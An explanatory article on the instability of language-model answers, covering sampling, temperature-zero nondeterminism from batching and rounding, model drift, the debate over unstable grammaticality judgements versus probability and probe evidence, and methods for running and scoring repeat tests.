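Two answers to the same question can diverge over a trivial choice of word. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, recorded the probabilities at one such point. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. They found such near-ties are common in reasoning models.

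An evaluator who can see the reasoning should compare two conflicting runs and find the first point where they make different claims. An earlier difference in wording may have caused the runs to diverge, but it does not explain why they disagree. In the karate example, the runs agree on the price per class but disagree about what it implies about missed classes.

If the service hides the reasoning, the evaluator can compare full answers with one-word answers. Dentella and colleagues found one-word answers more stable in their comprehension test. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, found that longer answers tended to be less stable. Neither result proves that length causes the instability, since harder questions may lead to both longer and less stable answers. Asking for one word also changes the question and may remove reasoning the model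 needs to answer correctly.

### Variation at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero normally selects greedy decoding, which should give the same text every time. Hosted models often still give different texts because the probabilities can change slightly between runs.

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and the same thing happens with the second 4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The sums inside a model are much longer, and a tiny difference in the result can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks higher. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) illustrates this with a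 sentence that greedy decoding completes with "eggs" in one run and "butter" in the next.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the timing of parallel operations on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the models. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, quotes and disputes this explanation. It points out that a GPU gives exactly the same result when it repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, even though it works in parallel.

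It attributes the variation to changes in the number of requests the server handles together. Servers group requests from different users into batches for efficiency, and the software may add numbers in a different order for a small batch than for a large one. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

Thinking Machines Lab tested this with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab replaced the software's arithmetic routines with versions that add numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000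 responses were identical.

The experiment is strong evidence for the cause, but it shows very little about whether a model's conclusions change. Queens is part of New York City, so the first difference between the answers was only in wording and didn't affect whether they were true.

Atil and colleagues measured changes in answers by giving five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times at temperature zero. They also fixed the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws. On some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs. The table shows some results for prompts that included a few solved examples.

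| Model and task | Same answer in all ten runs | Same text in all ten runs | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whether a path ends where it began | 99.6% | 46.0% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 50.0% | 0% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3-70B, college mathematics | 25.0% | 0% | 54.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 89.0% | 76.0% | 38.0% |

GPT-4o almost never changed its answer to the path question, which has only two options, although its wording changed more than half the time. In college mathematics, it changed its answer at least once on half of the questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo was much more stable on those questions but much less accurate, so choosing between the two by stability alone would have meant choosing the worse model for mathematics.

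The researchers could not see inside the hosted services, so they could only speculate about the cause. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual methods for speeding up a server, its output was deterministic, which fits the explanation from Thinking Machines Lab. The researchers also warn that their program extracted answers using many fixed patterns, and an answer it misread would look like a change in the model's answer.

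Rounding has larger effects on models that reason at length. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU number and batch size. They used BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps two to three significant digits. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, or nearly three problems. The standard deviation was below 2 points for the two models that did not write long reasoning. With a 32-bit format, which keeps about seven digits, accuracy on this test barely varied.

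On a larger set of 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of the same reasoning model's answers diverged somewhere in the text under BF16, but its accuracy varied by only about one point. Some changes from right to wrong probably cancelled changes from wrong to right, but the small variation in accuracy still suggests that most of the differences affected only the wording or the route to the answer.

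When two runs at temperature zero differ, their texts typically stay identical for a long stretch and then split at one word. At higher temperatures, runs usually diverge sooner. Rounding can change a choice only when the options were almost tied, so a changed verdict at temperature zero shows that the model was close to a tie somewhere. That near-tie may have been between two verdicts, or between two harmless words early in the reasoning.

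Someone who controls the server can remove this variation, but the model will run more slowly. In the first test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even with an improved version of its method. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that LMSYS, the group behind the model-serving software SGLang, reduced the average slowdown to about 34%. Its version also lets users set a seed for each request, which makes even sampled answers repeatable. Users of a hosted model can't control the batches, and *Stochastic CHAOS* adds that a different GPU model or a software update can also change the results.

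Repeatable answers help in tracking down a fault, but they make a repeat test useless. Under these conditions, ten runs at temperature zero, or with the same seed, produce the same answer ten times. All ten answers could be "yes" even if the model had assigned a probability of 51% to "yes" and 49% to "no". To estimate that split, an evaluator has to use a normal temperature and a different seed for each run.

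### Changes over hours, weeks and versions

Besides rounding differences, the probabilities can change between runs when the company changes the model or how it serves the model.

A model's answers can change considerably between versions. Chen and colleagues, cited by Cummins-Mburu and colleagues, found that GPT-4's accuracy in identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. A user who asked the same question in both months might have mistaken the effect of an update for chance variation.

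In principle, asking for a fixed version of a model, which providers call a snapshot, avoids this problem. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) tested this in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*. They gave one snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours from August to October 2025, at a temperature of 1, and scored each of the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The average score was 0.632, with no upward or downward trend over the three months.

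But Tschisgale and Wulff did find regular cycles. These accounted for about 20% of the variance in the averages of ten answers, and together they moved the expected score by up to 0.139 between its highest and lowest points. The pattern fitted a daily rhythm that differs between days of the week. The researchers suggest that providers may save computing power at busy times, for instance by sending requests to a compressed version of the model, but they did not test this explanation.

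The evidence for these cycles is limited. The study covers only one task and one model, and it counts a cycle as significant if it exceeds a 95% threshold obtained from shuffled data. The spacing of the reported cycles implies that the researchers examined nearly 90 frequencies. If the threshold applies to each frequency separately, chance alone would produce four or five significant cycles, compared with the six they found.

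Cycles of this size are too small to notice in a few runs. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so the average of ten answers varies by about 0.08 from sampling alone. An evaluator who wants a typical result can still guard against the cycles by spreading the runs over different hours and days.

The daily test is newer and covers more models. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tests leading models once a day on about 100 short tasks, some with text and some with images. Between 17 and 31 August 2026, the top three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, often swapped places. In a trial run in July, GPT-5.6 Sol may have got worse within days, and OpenAI reported on 29 July that it had changed the model after its release.

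The models could have swapped ranks in August without any of them changing. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of just ten tasks, its daily score will typically vary by one or two tasks through sampling alone, which is enough to reorder models with similar scores. The decline in July is better evidence of a real change because it coincides with an announced one, though the researchers say only that the results suggest it.

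The order of the answers can help distinguish drift from sampling. Suppose ten runs on successive days produce five yes-answers and then five no-answers. Five of each can come in 252 orders, and only two of those keep each kind of answer together. Sampling alone would put an even split in one of those two orders less than 1% of the time, so the evaluator should suspect an update.

An evaluator can check whether the model or the service has changed by asking a small set of control questions several times whenever they run the main test. If many answers shift on the same date, the model or the service has probably changed. If the answers to only one question shift, chance is a better explanation. This method requires a record of the date, time and exact model version for every run.

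### Earlier turns in the conversation

When someone repeats a question in the same conversation, the model's input also includes the first question and its answer, and both can affect the new answer.

A model that has just answered "yes" may become much more likely to answer "yes" again in the same conversation. Suppose its first answer comes from a 70/30 split, and each later answer has a 99% chance of repeating the previous one. If the question is asked ten times, all ten answers will agree about 91% of the time. In ten fresh sessions, they would all agree only about 3% of the time. Repeating the question in one conversation would therefore make a badly divided model look stable.

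The repetition might also have the opposite effect. People often repeat a question because they were not satisfied with the answer, and a model trained on human text may have picked up that pattern. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, a reply to the comprehension study by Dentella and colleagues, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model, like a person, may respond to a repeated question as if its previous answer was inadequate. Partly for that reason, they did not repeat questions in their own surveys of people. They report no experiment on the effect in models, so its size is unknown. If the effect is real, and if Dentella and colleagues repeated questions within the same conversation, it may explain some of the changed verdicts.

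How stable a model is across fresh sessions depends on both the temperature and how evenly the model's probabilities are divided between answers. Goldberg and colleagues also state that temperature determines this stability, but they leave out the division of probabilities. At a temperature of 1, a model with a 99/1 split between two answers will give the same answer in all ten runs about 90% of the time, while one with a 50/50 split will almost never do so.

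An evaluator can measure how repeating a question within a conversation affects the answers by asking it ten times in fresh sessions and ten times in one conversation. If the answers vary across the fresh sessions but are uniform in the conversation, the model is probably copying its earlier answers. If they switch more often in the conversation, the repetition is probably prompting the changes. The evaluator should turn off any feature that carries information between chats.

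## Whether unstable answers show that a rule is missing

Sampling, rounding errors, changes to the service and earlier messages can all change a model's answer even when what it has learned about grammar stays the same. Dentella and colleagues nonetheless took the changing answers in their 2023 experiment as a reason to consider that the models were applying no rule at all. That inference takes several steps, some weaker than others.

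### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A speaker who has a grammatical rule gives the same verdict on a sentence every time, apart from lapses.
2. A language model that had the rule would do so too.
3. The models' verdicts on the same sentence often changed.
4. Therefore the models did not have the rule.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the repeated tests support the third one well.

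The first premise is only roughly true. In the later comparison with ChatGPT-4, people changed their verdict between one presentation of a sentence and the next almost 10% of the time. *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (Leivada, Dentella and Günther, 2024) describes people as "largely stable". That description is fair, but it weakens the argument, because if a system with the rule still occasionally changes its verdict, a changed verdict is evidence that the rule is missing but doesn't prove it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often verdicts would change with the rule and without it.

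The second premise assumes that a yes or no answer reveals a model's grammar as directly as it reveals a person's. Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a speaker knows of the language, from performance, which is what the speaker does on a given occasion. A tired reader can misjudge a sentence despite knowing the rule. The linguist Roni Katzir, whom Hu and Levy quote, denies that models have this gap between competence and performance, and says that when they fail "it is their competence that is at fault". As Hu and Levy understand him, the next-word probabilities depend only on the network and the preceding text, and the network computes them in full every time, so extra time can't help it as it helps a reader who is lost in a long sentence.

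Hu and Levy think the distinction between competence and performance can apply to models if competence means the information in the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, and performance means its answers to questions about those sentences. They note that a model's errors may disappear when the prompt contains worked examples or when the model writes out its reasoning first. That fits their view, though the model could also learn something new from worked examples.

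Hu and Levy found that answers were generally a poorer guide than probabilities in models including text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, both of which were in the 2023 study. They judged an answer by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word, without sampling either, so random sampling cannot explain the gap. Something is lost between how a model handles a sentence and how it answers a question about that sentence, before any random draw.

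*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also tests whether a model's answers to questions like "Is the following sentence grammatically correct?" reflect its own grammatical generalisations, and concludes that they do not.

### The same sentences as minimal pairs

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) took the 80 sentences from the original experiment and wrote a counterpart to each, with matching wording and a difference only in the grammatical feature under test. They then checked whether text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 gave the grammatical sentence in each pair the higher probability.

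Both models did so 100% of the time, or close to it, for every phenomenon except center embedding. People also did badly on center embedding, with 47.1% of their judgements correct. The same two models answered the yes/no question correctly only 59% and 56% of the time.

The models' probabilities also correlated with people's judgments. Hu and colleagues measured each sentence's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, and subtracted that of its counterpart. The less surprising a sentence was relative to its counterpart, the more people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003. Squaring the correlations shows that these differences account for about 55% and 45% of the variation in human acceptance.

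A model that sorts nearly every pair correctly gives grammatical sentences a negative difference and ungrammatical ones a positive difference. People accept more of the grammatical sentences, so this sorting alone produces part of that correlation. The correlations therefore don't by themselves show that the models match finer differences in people's judgments.

Hu and colleagues also questioned whether the test sentences were labelled correctly. One group of people judged the anaphora sentences as expected, while another accepted all of them. The versions labelled ungrammatical used "themselves" for a single person, which many English speakers find normal. Sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" were also accepted by 43% of participants, although the original researchers had labelled them ungrammatical.

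This disagreement matters for stability as well as accuracy. Suppose a model accepted the sentence about Gary as often as people do, in 43% of runs. Two runs would then give different answers 49% of the time, even though each person might follow a consistent rule. There is no evidence that the tested models worked this way, but a model trained on the writing of millions of people may not learn the grammar of any one of them.

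There is some evidence that a model can switch between standards. Goldberg and colleagues asked 120 people to rate sentences from 1 to 7. "Dogs dogs dog dogs", which linguists class as grammatical, averaged 2.08. GPT-4o rated a similar sentence about rats 2 when given the same instructions as the people, and 7 when asked for the ratings of professional linguists. The comparison covers only seven sentences, but it suggests that "Is this grammatically correct?" doesn't specify whose standard applies, and that a model could apply different standards in different runs.

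Hu and colleagues last re-analyzed the form of the answer. In the original experiment, people had pressed one of two keys, while the models could write anything. Hu and colleagues gave four models the instruction that people had seen, to respond with C for a correct sentence and N for an incorrect one. The yes-bias disappeared for all except text-davinci-002. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people, even by the original answer key.

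However, the two older models stayed near chance. For text-davinci-003, the new instruction removed the bias without making the verdicts accurate, so the bias had not been masking an ability to judge grammar well. The re-analysis reports no repeated runs, so it provides evidence about whether a rule is missing but not about how often verdicts change.

### The charge of double standards

The original researchers replied in the same journal. *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) objected that the re-analysis applied different standards to people and models. People had judged one sentence at a time, while the models were scored by comparing the probabilities of two sentences.

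Leivada and colleagues argue that if probability reflects grammar, some cut-off on surprisal should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found in Hu and colleagues' data classified 60% of sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, almost exactly the accuracy of the models' answers. In their longer article, they repeated the search on two datasets with 13 open models, and the best cut-offs classified between 55% and 61% of sentences correctly.

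Leivada and colleagues also objected that some replies in the forced-choice test ignored the instruction. The re-analysis had counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", for example, as a C. When they scored such replies as wrong, people were again more accurate than the two older models. They also pointed out that the test sentences were online by the time GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were tested on them. The first objection is fair but changes little, since the two older models were near chance anyway. The second leaves real doubt about the newer models' scores.

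The more serious objection concerns the cut-off, and Hu and colleagues answered it in their 2025 paper on string probability. A sentence with a grammatical error can still be probable if its message is common, so they expect any probability cut-off to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly, even when the model detects the errors.

The paper's second argument does not depend on a theory of messages. Grammatical sentences have no maximum length, and very long ones have vanishingly small probabilities. So if a model gives an ungrammatical sentence any probability above zero, infinitely many grammatical sentences are less probable. No cut-off on raw probability could then separate all grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, however well the model had learned the grammar. That a cut-off fails is therefore only weak evidence that the model has not learned the grammar.

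Leivada and colleagues respond that people need no second sentence, so a model that needs one already differs from them. But the researcher needs the pair, to cancel out the message and see what is left, and string probability cannot settle whether the model needs it too. They do establish that success on pairs falls short of what people do when they reject a single sentence.

The two sides are also partly defending different claims. Leivada and colleagues say the 2023 paper claimed only that the tested models could not judge the limits of grammar as well as people in that task. They add that failure in one task does not predict failure in all. The claim about that one task has good support and is compatible with the models having learned the rules. The "strategy void" that Dentella and colleagues described in 2023 is a much stronger claim.

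Leivada and colleagues also suggest that the verdicts change because models cannot decide whether a sentence is good, and so oscillate to raise their chance of giving some correct answers. This strategy would require a model to keep track of its earlier verdicts, which is impossible across fresh sessions. When a model's probabilities are divided between verdicts, random sampling produces the same pattern without any such strategy.

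### Surprising for other reasons

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, tested what else raises surprisal. They took 50 ordinary sentences and wrote four variants of each.

| Sentence | What the variant changes |
|---|---|
| John was craving a glass of cold water | The ordinary sentence |
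| John was craving a glass of cold beer | A less frequent phrase |
| John was craving a glass of water cold | An ungrammatical word order |
| John was craving a glass of cold tears | An odd thing to want, though possible to drink |
| John was craving a glass of cold laptops | A clash of meaning |

If surprisal were a marker of grammar, the wrong word order should have raised it most, but the clash of meaning raised it more in all eight models. Both of these, and the odd sentences, raised surprisal more than the less frequent phrase did in every model. The odd sentences did not differ significantly from the ungrammatical ones in seven models, and in the eighth they were more surprising. Leivada and colleagues conclude that ungrammaticality does not produce a distinct pattern of surprisal.

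This is a good reason not to infer from a sentence's surprisal that it is ungrammatical, but a poor reason to think that models have learned no grammar. Replacing "water" with "laptops" changes the message, so the pair isn't minimal in the sense Hu and colleagues require. Their account leaves open whether an error or an unlikely message lowers a sentence's probability more. The experiment also used only one kind of grammatical error, a swap of the last two words.

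### Detecting grammar inside the network

Researchers can avoid string probability by reading a network's internal activity instead. Two 2026 studies, one by Wang and colleagues and the other by Li and Kim, did this with linear probes. A linear probe is a classifier that can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in that activity, so it cannot work out much grammar by itself.

Wang and colleagues trained theirs without any labels from linguists. Their training data were 50,000 sentences from existing text, mostly grammatical, and damaged copies of them. "Analysts agreed", for example, became "Democratization Analysts constructed agreed". They then ran all the sentences through a model and recorded the numbers $h$ in one of its layers at the last token. The probe learned weights $w$ and a constant $c$ to predict which sentences were intact:

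$$P(\text{intact})=\sigma(w\cdot h+c)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. Unlike string probability, this score has a natural cut-off at 0.5 and doesn't require a second sentence to compare against.

The probes still outperformed string probability on linguists' test sentences, whose errors are much subtler than random damage, even when those sentences were not in pairs. The English-trained probes also worked in other languages. With Gemma-2-9B, the probe scored a randomly chosen grammatical Swedish sentence above a randomly chosen ungrammatical one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for string probability. In Chinese, the figures were 67% and 58%. String probability remained better on Dutch minimal pairs.

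The probe's scores correlated only weakly to moderately with string probability (between 0.09 and 0.47), so it was not just measuring probability in another way. Li and Kim tested this more directly by fitting probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe that relied on probability would learn to treat improbable sentences as grammatical. On new sentences, average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any of their 25 models.

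Li and Kim also found that a probe fitted on one grammatical phenomenon often worked on others, which suggests that the networks register violations in a fairly general way. But the strength of the signal varied greatly with model size. When they fitted one probe per model and tried it on 67 sets of test sentences, it succeeded on 13% of the sets for the smallest Qwen3 model they tested and 94% for the largest. Some grammar probes also responded to differences in plausibility and similar properties, so they do not fully separate grammar from meaning.

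These results count against the claim that models cannot represent grammar as distinct from likelihood. They are weaker evidence about the models in the 2023 experiment, which had all had further training that their verdicts depended on. Wang and colleagues used only base models, which have had pretraining but no instruction tuning, because instruction tuning changes next-token probabilities in ways that would have confounded the comparison. A base model's distinction between grammar and likelihood may or may not affect the answers of a chat model built from it.

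A more telling experiment would test whether changing the internal signal in a chat model also changes its yes-or-no answer. Millière argues that such interventions, combined with careful control over models' training data, could let experiments on models constrain theories of human language.

### Nine ways to get a judgement

Results also depend on how the researcher gets the model's judgement. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues, 2025) compared nine methods on 67,000 English and 16,000 Chinese minimal pairs.

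Three methods compared the probabilities of the bare sentences, one without and two with a correction for length. Three more did the same after placing each sentence in a template such as "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable". A seventh put both sentences into one template. The eighth asked the model to choose between sentences A and B. The ninth asked a yes/no question about each sentence separately and computed

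$$\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

It then picked the sentence with the higher value. The table shows the percentage of English pairs that four of the methods got right.

| Method | Llama-3 | Llama-3-Instruct | Qwen2 | Qwen2-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the bare sentence | 79.6 | 77.1 | 80.4 | 79.7 |
| Probability within a template | 84.4 | 83.5 | 83.9 | 80.1 |
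| Choice between A and B | 77.4 | 81.9 | 80.8 | 82.5 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 73.6 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 86.8 |

For comparison, the majority vote of 20 people was right on 88.6% of these pairs. The probability of "Yes" was the best method for five of the six models in English, and the template method was best for every model in Chinese. Ide and colleagues conclude that asking a model about grammar can work very well with the right technique, and they criticise Hu and Levy for trying only basic versions.

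The two Llama-3 columns give the most direct evidence on whether a rule is missing. The second model is the first one after further training, including instruction tuning. That training slightly lowered the accuracy of its sentence probabilities, from 79.6% to 77.1%, but raised the accuracy of its yes/no probabilities by 15 points. If sentence probabilities are a fair measure of the grammar a model has learned, the first Llama-3 did poorly on the question mainly because its answers reflected that grammar poorly. Further training did not have this effect on Qwen2, so the Llama-3 result does not hold for every model.

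The winning method also uses the probabilities behind the answers, which the printed words don't show. Suppose a model says "yes" to a grammatical sentence with a probability of 95% and to its ungrammatical counterpart with a probability of 80%. The method picks the right sentence because "yes" is more probable for it. Someone who asks about the ungrammatical sentence ten times will see about eight yes-answers and two no-answers, and will call the model both unstable and wrong, even though the underlying probabilities are the same.

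Every combination of model and method had trouble with pairs in which the bad sentence has the same words as the good one in a different order. This fits poorly with Dentella and colleagues' suggestion that models do better when word order alone reveals the rule.

### Three readings of an unstable verdict

Three explanations fit the evidence when a model's verdicts change, and each makes different predictions. The model may have no rule, so its answers don't depend on grammar. It may have a graded tendency, with no sharp boundary, so that "yes" becomes more likely the better a sentence fits the patterns it has learned. Or it may have learned the rule but give answers that don't reflect it.

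| Reading | Repeated answers | Minimal pairs, measured by probability |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Equally many yes-answers to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | Right about half the time |
| Graded tendency | Steady on clear cases, mixed on borderline ones | Right on clear cases, unreliable on borderline ones |
| Rule that the answers don't convey | Mixed or wrong even on clear cases, and sensitive to how the question is put | Right even where the answers are mixed |

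The first reading fails as a general account of the 2023 models. Even text-davinci-003, with its strong yes-bias, accepted grammatical sentences somewhat more often than ungrammatical ones, and the minimal-pair results show far more sensitivity to grammaticality. The first reading might still be true of particular constructions, such as center embedding.

The third reading best explains why two models could score near the maximum on pairs but near chance in their answers. The second fits newer models, which seem to answer consistently on easy sentences and vary on very hard ones. Both readings can be true. Even the internal probes don't separate the two kinds of sentence perfectly, so what a model's answers fail to convey may itself be a matter of degree.

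A defender of the original argument could object that if a rule does not show up in judgements, it is not the kind speakers have. Dentella and colleagues count the ability to recognise violations as part of knowing a language. On that definition, the models lacked the rule, but their low accuracy is enough to show this and their instability adds little. If having a rule means having a generalisation that shapes how one handles sentences, the answers are indirect evidence, and the probabilities and probes are evidence too. Much of the dispute depends on which definition one uses, and counting more changed judgements won't resolve it.

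### Steady answers without a rule, and changing answers with one

A small model of the yes/no answer shows why stability and having a rule can come apart. Let $p$ be the probability of "yes". Let $b$ be the model's bias towards yes, $k$ its sensitivity to grammar, and $\tau$ the temperature. Let $g$ be 1 for a grammatical sentence and −1 for an ungrammatical one. Then suppose

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{b+k\,g}{\tau}$$

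The table gives the probability of "yes" for three invented models.

| Bias and sensitivity | Grammatical, temperature 1 | Ungrammatical, temperature 1 | Verdicts as temperature approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b=2$, $k=0$ | 88% | 88% | yes to both |
| $b=1.5$, $k=0.5$ | 88% | 73% | yes to both |
| $b=0$, $k=0.5$ | 62% | 38% | yes to the first, no to the second |

Near temperature zero, all three models are perfectly stable. The first has no sensitivity to grammar and is stable only because of its bias. The third judges every sentence correctly, but it is no more sensitive to grammar than the second, which accepts every sentence. So ten identical answers at temperature zero show which way a model leans, but not why.

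The third model distinguishes the two kinds of sentence in every case, although its answers at a temperature of 1 are so unstable that ten runs on one sentence would all agree less than 1% of the time. Even at that temperature, the majority of a large enough number of runs would be right.

The second model shows a limit of the check in which Dentella and colleagues kept only the majority answers. Their result rules out the possibility that a model judges correctly apart from rare slips that are equally likely in both directions. A model could still be sensitive to grammar but strongly biased toward one answer. The second model is always less likely to answer "yes" when a sentence is ungrammatical, but its majority answer to every sentence is "yes".

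Suppose ten runs of a question split evenly, five against five. If the model had learned the rule and its answers conveyed it 99% of the time, an even split would occur about once in 40 million sets of ten runs. An even split therefore almost rules out a rule that the answers express clearly. But it would occur about 25% of the time if the model were guessing, and just as often if the model had learned the rule but its answers failed to convey it, so we can't use the split to distinguish between these two cases.

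Comparing the answers to both sentences of a minimal pair can help interpret an unstable answer. Suppose a model answers yes to "The key to the cabinets is on the table" in 45 of 50 fresh sessions and to the version with "are" in 25 of 50. Its answers to the second sentence are evenly split, but the difference of 20 yes answers still shows that it responds to the change of verb.

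## Running a repeat test and reading the counts

A count such as 45 yes-answers in 50 runs is informative only if every run used the same question and conditions, and if there were enough runs to make luck an unlikely explanation. In a good example of such a test, *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked each of three models 500 legal questions 20 times each, for a total of 10,000 runs per model.

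The questions came from decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented, so there was a serious argument on both sides. OpenAI's model o1 condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each party. It also changed the names, because the published decisions were almost certainly in the tested models' training data. Each question ended with an instruction to think step by step about which party should win.

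### Setting up the runs

The evaluator first fixes the exact text of the question, including any accompanying instructions and documents, and records the model's exact name. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested gpt-4o-2024-11-20, claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022 and gemini-1.5-pro-002, and "GPT-4o" alone would not have identified the version. They set the temperature to 0 and chose the other settings to make the output as repeatable as possible, because they wanted to know whether the models were unstable even then. An evaluator testing how a product behaves in ordinary use should keep the product's own settings.

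The record of each run should include more than the date, time and model version. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, the minimal record in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also includes the task, the trial and the full configuration, including the prompts and tools.

The evaluator should also decide what counts as the same verdict before reading any answers, because someone who decides afterwards can choose rules that make the model look more or less stable. The legal questions allowed only two verdicts, but a model asked whether a sentence is grammatical may reply that it depends on the dialect. Answers that take no side can go in a third category, as long as a move into or out of it counts as a change.

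A scoring rule can also hide changes in a model's answers. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) asked each question three times and scored replies such as "unclear" or "maybe" as wrong. It called a question stable if all three answers were right or all three were wrong. If the right answer is yes and a model replies "no", "unclear" and "no", the question counts as stable even though the model gave two different replies. Recording each verdict before marking it right or wrong avoids this problem.

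Every run should start in a fresh session, and agents also need a fresh environment. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested models on business tasks such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and reset the database before each attempt. Otherwise, a refund from the first attempt would still be in the database during the second.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) points out that separate sessions can still share conditions, such as the state of a cache. Ten runs within a minute are fine for finding out how a model answers now, but estimating how it will answer over the coming month requires runs spread over time.

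### Turning free text into verdicts

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had each model write a full legal analysis, then asked in a second request which party should prevail. This gave them a clear verdict without cutting the reasoning short. But if an analysis ends without choosing a side, the second request forces a choice, which may cause some of the measured instability.

Whoever codes the answers should not know which verdict is correct. Someone who knows that the answer is "no" will be inclined to read a rambling reply as a no. Shuffling the answers also helps, so that the coder doesn't read ten replies to one question in a row and start to expect a particular verdict in the eleventh.

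A model can code the answers, but it may code the same answer differently from one run to the next. *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026) reports ten runs of several models that sorted text into categories. Agreement was measured by kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, kappa ranged from 0.363 to 0.468. Inconsistent coding can make a model's answers seem to vary more than they do. Coding the same answers twice shows how large this effect is.

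Some answers contain no single verdict. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to recommend a course of action in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They collected 20 responses to the same prompt and compared all 190 pairs with BERTScore, which matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, taking context into account. Their inconsistency score is the average of 1 minus BERTScore. It is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones.

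To interpret the scores in between, the researchers altered ordinary answers in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, and reordering words or sentences produced 0.17. Changing the meaning while keeping the wording as similar as possible produced 0.37. They therefore treated scores of 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning. All five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave responses that differed in meaning by this standard.

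The score measures how much two texts differ, but not whether they conflict. One pair of GPT-4 responses scored 0.73, although both recommended diplomacy through the United Nations and stronger defences for the same naval task force. That is twice the average score for texts whose meaning the researchers had deliberately changed. If the advice amounts to a decision, such as whether to open fire, recording which choice each response makes is more useful than measuring similarity.

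It also helps to code the verdict separately from the reasons. Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, had DeepSeek-V3 answer 44 questions about one research paper eight times, each time in a new context window. Across runs, answers to questions about what the paper did had an average similarity of 0.750 out of 1, compared with 0.551 for questions about why. Reasons can vary in wording more than facts can, so part of that gap may be harmless.

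### What to count

Suppose a model answers yes in 14 of 20 runs, and yes is correct. The evaluator can summarise the result in several ways.

| Measure | Result for this question | Requires the correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the majority answer | 70% | no |
| Whether the verdict changed at all | it did | no |
| Share of correct runs | 70% | yes |
| Chance that eight runs are all correct (pass^8) | about 2% | yes |

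The share of runs that give the majority answer shows how divided the model is on one question. With two possible answers, that share can't fall below 50%, so small tests make models look steadier than they are. A model that answers at random averages a majority share of 62% in ten runs and 59% in twenty.

Over a whole set of questions, the simplest measure is the share of questions whose answer changed at least once. This share depends heavily on the number of runs, so two tests can be compared only if they used the same number. A verdict that a model gives 5% of the time will turn up at least once in 14% of three-run tests but 64% of twenty-run tests. Unlike the count of oscillations in the grammar experiments, neither this measure nor the majority share reflects the order of the answers.

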